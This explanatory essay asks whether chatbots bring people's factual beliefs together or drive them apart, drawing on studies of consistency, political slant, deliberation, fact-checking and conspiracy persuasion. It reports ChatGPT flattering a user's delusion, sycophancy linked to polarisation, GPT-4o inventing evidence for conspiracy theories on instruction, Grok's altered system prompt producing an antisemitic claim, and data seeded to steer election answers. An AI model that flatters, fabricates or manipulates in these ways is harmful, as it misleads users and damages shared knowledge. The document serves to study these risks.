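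## Do chatbots bring people's beliefs about facts together or drive them apart?

Chatbot users each get a separate answer, but the answers may agree. Suppose two neighbours ask a chatbot when the last train leaves. If it tells them both nine o'clock, they will believe the same thing. If it fits its answers to what each of them already thinks, one may become more confident that the train leaves at eight and the other that it leaves at nine. Writers on the subject disagree about which will be more common.

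### Printing presses and television networks

Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, calls a communication technology *diverging* if it makes people's pictures of the world less alike, and *converging* if it makes them more alike. The printing press was a diverging technology because it let Protestants spread their ideas across sixteenth-century Europe and let scholars compare old texts and see where they contradicted each other. American network television was a converging one. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed the news on one of three networks, all of which relied heavily on official sources.

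Matthews counts social media as diverging, because its algorithms choose different material for each user. He thinks language models are converging, because companies train them on very similar text and because a model behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it some context. His example is an argument on X about Renee Good, whom a federal immigration agent had shot dead in her car in Minneapolis. Users asked Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she hadn't, which displeased many of the conservatives in the thread. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

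Network television also shows that people can converge on an incomplete picture. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against segregation in the South. A few years later, Smith could say the same things without trouble.

The philosopher Dan Williams makes the stronger claim in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026) that chatbots' answers converge on expert opinion. In a passage that Roper (2026) quotes in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, he calls language models "a technocratising force" because they return to experts some of the influence that social media gave to the public. According to the news site Hvylya, he compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, which would gather facts scientifically and explain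 them to citizens. Williams also thinks that people may accept expert opinion more readily from a chatbot than from an expert, who can seem condescending.

Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds a commercial reason for chatbots to be accurate. AI companies' most important customers are businesses, and lawyers and bankers will pay only for models that get facts right. Everyone else then benefits from the same accuracy.

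In March 2026 the Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, tested the idea with a simulation based on tens of thousands of survey answers about politics. The answers came from the Cooperative Election Study, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Every chatbot he tested steered conversations away from the most extreme positions, even when it had information about the user's politics. Grok steered towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered towards the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed that elections had been rigged or that vaccines cause autism, though such beliefs are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

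A simulation can show in which direction chatbots shift people's beliefs, but not how far real people's beliefs move. Different chatbots also move people toward different positions. If conservatives mostly use Grok and liberals mostly use the others, both groups could become more moderate and still end up on opposite sides of the centre.

*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, objects that the survey was built to emphasise differences between American parties, so its "far left" is roughly where Barack Obama stands. It also objects to treating moderate views as true ones, which is a good objection when the views are about facts. If one neighbour thinks the last train leaves at eight and another thinks ten, nine is the moderate view, but the train may not leave at nine. The result about vaccines and elections is therefore better evidence for Williams than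 the movement towards the centre is, because it concerns claims that are true or false.

### Hallucinating with a chatbot

The argument that chatbots drive people's beliefs apart starts from sycophancy, which developers can produce by training models on people's approval. Matthews himself says sycophancy worries him most, though he suspects it leads to delusions only in a minority of users, after very long conversations.

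In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Lucy Osler argues that people can hallucinate *with* a chatbot, in addition to the more familiar problem of believing false statements it produces. She uses the theory of *distributed cognition*, on which thinking can take place partly outside the head, in the tools a person relies on. For example, if someone relies on a diary to remember, a mistake in the diary becomes a mistake in her memory. Unlike a diary, a chatbot is also a conversation partner, so it can affirm a user's false belief and add to it, and the user can build on what it adds.

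Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital avatar that she could use to bring him back. ChatGPT encouraged her with messages such as "You're not crazy. You're at the edge of something." Doctors treated her in hospital for psychosis. According to Longreads, hers was the first case of AI-associated psychosis reported in a peer-reviewed journal.

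A single case can't show how often this happens, and her belief was about her family, not a public matter. But the same mechanism could affect shared facts. Osler compares a personalised chatbot to a cult that fits in a pocket. Members of a real cult share their false beliefs, while each user of a sycophantic chatbot could acquire different ones.

Osler also doubts that companies will want to stop it. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* recounts her example of August 2025, when users disliked a less sycophantic ChatGPT and OpenAI promised to make it "warmer and friendlier". If profits depend on how much people enjoy using a chatbot, companies have a financial reason to make it flatter users. Kotran's argument about business customers supports the opposite conclusion. Both may be right about different products, since a law firm and a lonely teenager want different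 things and a company can sell them differently trained models.

### Whether the facts depend on who asks

If models converge as Matthews expects, different people should get the same facts. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as housing costs and the security of the border with Mexico. They repeated each request for 100 invented Americans, giving the model details such as the person's age, sex, education and occupation. Software then turned each answer into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{u}$ or $\mathbf{v}$, and compared answers in pairs by cosine similarity:

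$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Two answers with the same meaning should score close to 1. The models' averages ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4, with a mean of 0.86. Answers were most alike on the trade deficit and least alike on housing costs.

Models vary their answers even when the same person asks twice, so the researchers also put one question, about genetically modified food, to each model 100 times for a single invented person. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different people were less alike than repeated answers to one person. If the person made no difference, 20 or more models would show this pattern by chance about once in 500 times. But when the researchers compared only the names in the answers, such as agencies and organisations, only 14 of the 25 models varied more between people,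 close to the 12 or 13 expected by chance. The models seem to have changed their emphasis more than the things they mentioned.

In one example of a change in emphasis, Qwen3-Max was asked whether the border was secure and began some answers with facts about enforcement and others with facts about geography. The people whose answers began with enforcement were 39 years old on average, and those whose answers began with geography were 21. Both sets of facts are true, but the two groups would come away with different ideas of what the question was about.

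The similarity score also falls when a model adapts its answers to users in harmless ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its score by giving users under 21 simpler answers, for example by comparing border documents to a library card. Because the score measures similarity and not accuracy, a model that told everyone that Sydney is the capital of Australia would score very well.

People don't usually give a chatbot a list of their demographic details, but it may remember earlier conversations. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton tested how this memory affects ChatGPT's answers, using 160 people's own accounts in the last days before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Each account sent the same questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which weren't told which answers used memory,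 rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

In these preliminary results, turning memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of a point on that scale. The average shift was small, but some answers changed a lot. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it. The answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate, though the judges found outright recommendations in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. As in ConsistencyAI, the slant came mostly from emphasis, and the sources were much the same.

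So far, the evidence on the content of chatbots' answers favours Matthews, though it also shows a modest tendency in the other direction. Users would find that tendency hard to notice because they don't see the answers other people get.

### What conversations do to disagreement

Similar answers from chatbots don't necessarily make people's beliefs more alike. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx compared conversations with chatbots to *deliberative polls*. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses a policy in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the same survey again. The researchers took 65 proposals on topics such as taxes, voting and energy from four of these polls. They assigned 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six models, three-quarters about the proposals and the rest, as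 a control group, about travel.

About 44% of those who discussed the proposals reported changing their views. On average, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the original polls, which didn't happen in the control group. As Matthews would predict, the study found no reliable difference between the effects of the six models, even though they came from rival companies, including xAI and DeepSeek.

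But Democrats and Republicans didn't get closer together after the chatbot conversations. The average gap between them grew by 0.03 points on a ten-point scale, a change too small to distinguish from zero. In the deliberative polls, it had shrunk by 0.31 points. The gap can stay the same even if everyone learns the same thing. If Democrats start at 7 and Republicans at 4, and a conversation moves both groups up by half a point, the gap is still 3 points.

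The spread of opinions within the whole group grew slightly, but it didn't differ reliably from the control group's, so it is weak evidence that the chatbots drove people apart. A ten-minute chat is also a much smaller intervention than a deliberative poll, and participants don't have to listen to a person who disagrees. The proposals were about what governments should do, and two people can agree on what a tax would cost but disagree about whether to have it. The parties may therefore have moved closer on the facts without moving closer on policy.

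Headlines are a better test of people's beliefs about facts. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) asked 705 Americans how much they trusted true and false political headlines, then had them check the headlines with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot searched only left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and was told to reflect left-wing principles. Another searched only right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and was told to reflect right-wing principles. Some participants used both versions, and others chose one.

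Chatbot fact checks raised participants' trust in true headlines and lowered their trust in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to their own. The chatbot's politics mattered only for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant, where a chatbot that also seemed distant raised trust by less. This supports the hope that chatbots with different owners could still lead people to the same facts. But participants also changed their minds when the chatbot's verdict was wrong or inconclusive, so a mistaken fact check could lead people to agree on a falsehood.

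The best non-experimental evidence for divergence comes from r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied 6.9 million posts and comments by about 334,000 people. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment's politics by its use of phrases that Democrats or Republicans favoured in Congress, such as "gun violence" on the left and "voter ID laws" on the right.

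After the release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' comments more conservative. The average change was enough to move a typical liberal or conservative into the most extreme 30% of their own side. Comments also became less toxic. Wang and colleagues attribute the polarisation to sycophancy. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they replied to, and since people mostly reply to those who agree with them, echoing makes each side more extreme.

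This explanation depends on identifying AI-assisted comments, which the researchers couldn't do reliably. They labeled the 30% of comments that a detector scored as least human as AI-assisted, regardless of how many people really used ChatGPT. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, although nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. The change in vocabulary is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the detector. But it shows only how people's writing changed over three months, with a model that is now very old. Someone who starts writing "death tax" instead of "estate tax" moves to the right on this measure, even if she hasn't changed her mind about any fact.

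### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

These studies leave open whether models move people towards the truth because true claims are easier to argue for, or only because of how developers trained and instructed the models. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that researchers had told to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. A fact-checking model with web access classified 91% of the theories as false.

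The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| Experiment and model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o with its safeguards removed (1,092 people) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2. Ordinary GPT-4o (814 people) | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3. Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments (818 people) | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4. Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
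| 4. Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4. Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the model moved people about equally far in either direction. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, one participant in the second experiment went from 49% to 99% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aeroplanes to control people's behaviour.

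People also rated the model that argued for a theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued against one was challenging their judgment. If so, people will often find an honest chatbot less pleasant to talk to.

In the first experiment, belief moved by 40 points or more for 16% of those who heard arguments against the theory, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it, a difference that the averages don't show. It seems easier to persuade many people that a false theory might have something in it than to convince them that it is true. After the experiment, a second conversation that corrected the model's false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had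 been 99% confident about the chemicals ended at 10%. But participants got these corrections straight away, and outside an experiment a misled user might never get one.

In the third experiment, telling the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against one roughly unchanged. Plainly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of the claims made in favour. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't do so, and it often argued against the theory once it started presenting accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points.

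Accuracy didn't remove the effect entirely, because a model can still mislead people with true statements. Even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a theory raised belief by about 5 points. In the fourth experiment, Claude raised belief the most of the three models in the table that took part, even though it made the smallest share of false claims when promoting a theory (41%, against 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini).

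When told to promote a theory, a fourth model, GPT-5.2, instead argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, although the researchers had given it permission to invent evidence. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a model that favours the truth even when instructed otherwise, but the other three companies hadn't done so with the models tested here, all of which now have successors.

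Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After they heard arguments against the theory, the proportion who would probably share a post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory affected posting much less, even when they came from models that changed beliefs a great deal. People seem more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe. This would slow the spread of falsehoods, but it could also leave a society with false beliefs that few people mention, so that neighbours don't know how much they disagree.

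These experiments show that the direction in which a chatbot moves its users depends largely on its training and instructions. They don't show what chatbots do in ordinary use, because the models were instructed to persuade. Participants' politics made no reliable difference to how far they moved, but people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions.

### When everyone has the same source

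If millions of people do come to agree because they consult the same chatbot, it matters how their mistakes are related. Suppose 101 people each answer a factual question for themselves, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Their majority is wrong only if at least 51 of them are wrong at once:

$$P = \sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.2^{k}\, 0.8^{101-k}$$

This is less than one in 100 billion. Now suppose they all consult the same chatbot, which is wrong 5% of the time, and believe its answers. Each person is a quarter as likely to be wrong as before, but they are all wrong at the same time, so the majority is wrong 5% of the time.

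The change isn't gradual. The table shows what happens if some of the 101 people consult the chatbot and the rest answer for themselves.

| People who consult the chatbot | Average chance that a person is wrong | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | less than 1 in 100 billion |
| 20 | 17% | less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 40 | 14% | 3.5% |
| 60 | 11% | 5% |
| 101 | 5% | 5% |

When 20 people use the chatbot, the others nearly always outvote its mistakes. When 40 do, the others usually can't, because the majority will be wrong if just 11 of the remaining 61 people are also wrong.

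Real people are never this independent. They read the same newspapers and hear the same rumours, so without chatbots a real majority would be wrong far more often than one time in 100 billion. For many questions, it also doesn't matter whether the majority is right. If 101 patients each look up a dose of medicine, a source that is wrong 5% of the time is better than 101 guesses that are wrong 20% of the time. The majority matters when people decide something together, as in an election, and when a community relies on its members to notice mistakes. If 20 people out of 101 have the wrong time for the last train, the other 81 can correct them. But if everyone got the same wrong time from the same chatbot, nobody disagrees, so nobody has a reason to check the timetable.

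More chatbots would help if they made different mistakes. If three chatbots are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, at least two of them are wrong about the same yes-or-no question only 0.7% of the time. But Matthews expects models to agree because companies train them on similar text, and models trained on the same text are likely to share some of its errors. The more the models converge, the fewer of one chatbot's errors a second chatbot will catch.

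### Who can steer the source

A source that many people share is also worth trying to influence, and its owner can do so most easily. In July 2025 xAI changed Grok's *system prompt*, the instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. According to Fortune (2025), an update two months earlier had included instructions not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The new version included instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if Grok could substantiate them. Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the non-profit CivAI, told Fortune that such a change can alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

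In *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*, Werdmuller quotes an updated Grok's answer, which TechCrunch found. When a user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films, Grok answered yes and claimed that Jewish executives dominate the major studios and that this influences what films contain.

Matthews draws the opposite lesson from Grok, because its answer about the Minneapolis shooting contradicted many of Musk's own supporters. Both examples are real, and they are consistent if training on a huge amount of shared text gives models similar habits, which an owner can override on particular subjects. Costello and colleagues' experiments suggest that overriding them is easy, since a paragraph of instructions was enough to make most of their models argue for theories that the same models would argue against when told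 to.

When a chatbot gives everyone similar answers, an owner who changes those answers reaches more people. Grok 4 had the highest score in ConsistencyAI, so if xAI changed what Grok said about a subject, people of every age and occupation would probably get much the same change. Outsiders can sometimes read a system prompt, but a change in the training data or in how raters score answers is much harder for them to detect.

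People outside the company can also steer a chatbot by publishing material for it to find. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, discusses a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, a website about the 2026 midterms. One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, built the site with AI to influence chatbots' answers. In the Post's tests, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from non-profits, but in a second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief as well. The chatbots of three competing companies had converged on a source, but not for the reason Williams hopes for.

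Governments have influence as customers. President Trump's 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for language models that federal agencies use. The *truth-seeking* principle, as quoted by Banyas and colleagues, is that models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". The *ideological neutrality* principle is that developers must not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas".

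A government could abuse these principles, as it could a legal duty to tell the truth, though few people would object to either principle as stated. The principles can also seem to conflict. If supporters of one party are more likely to believe that vaccines cause autism, a truthful answer will contradict more of them than of their opponents, and an official could call that bias. A company that wanted a federal contract would then have a reason to make the answer vaguer, and if it sold the same model to everyone, the public would get the vaguer answer too.

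Banyas and colleagues take the order to imply that factual answers should be the same no matter who asks. An agency could test that by sending the same questions from accounts with different political histories, as the Princeton researchers did. To test truthfulness as well, it would need to compare the answers with sources that neither the company nor the government controls. It would also need to publish the questions so that people who distrust both the company and the government could repeat the test.
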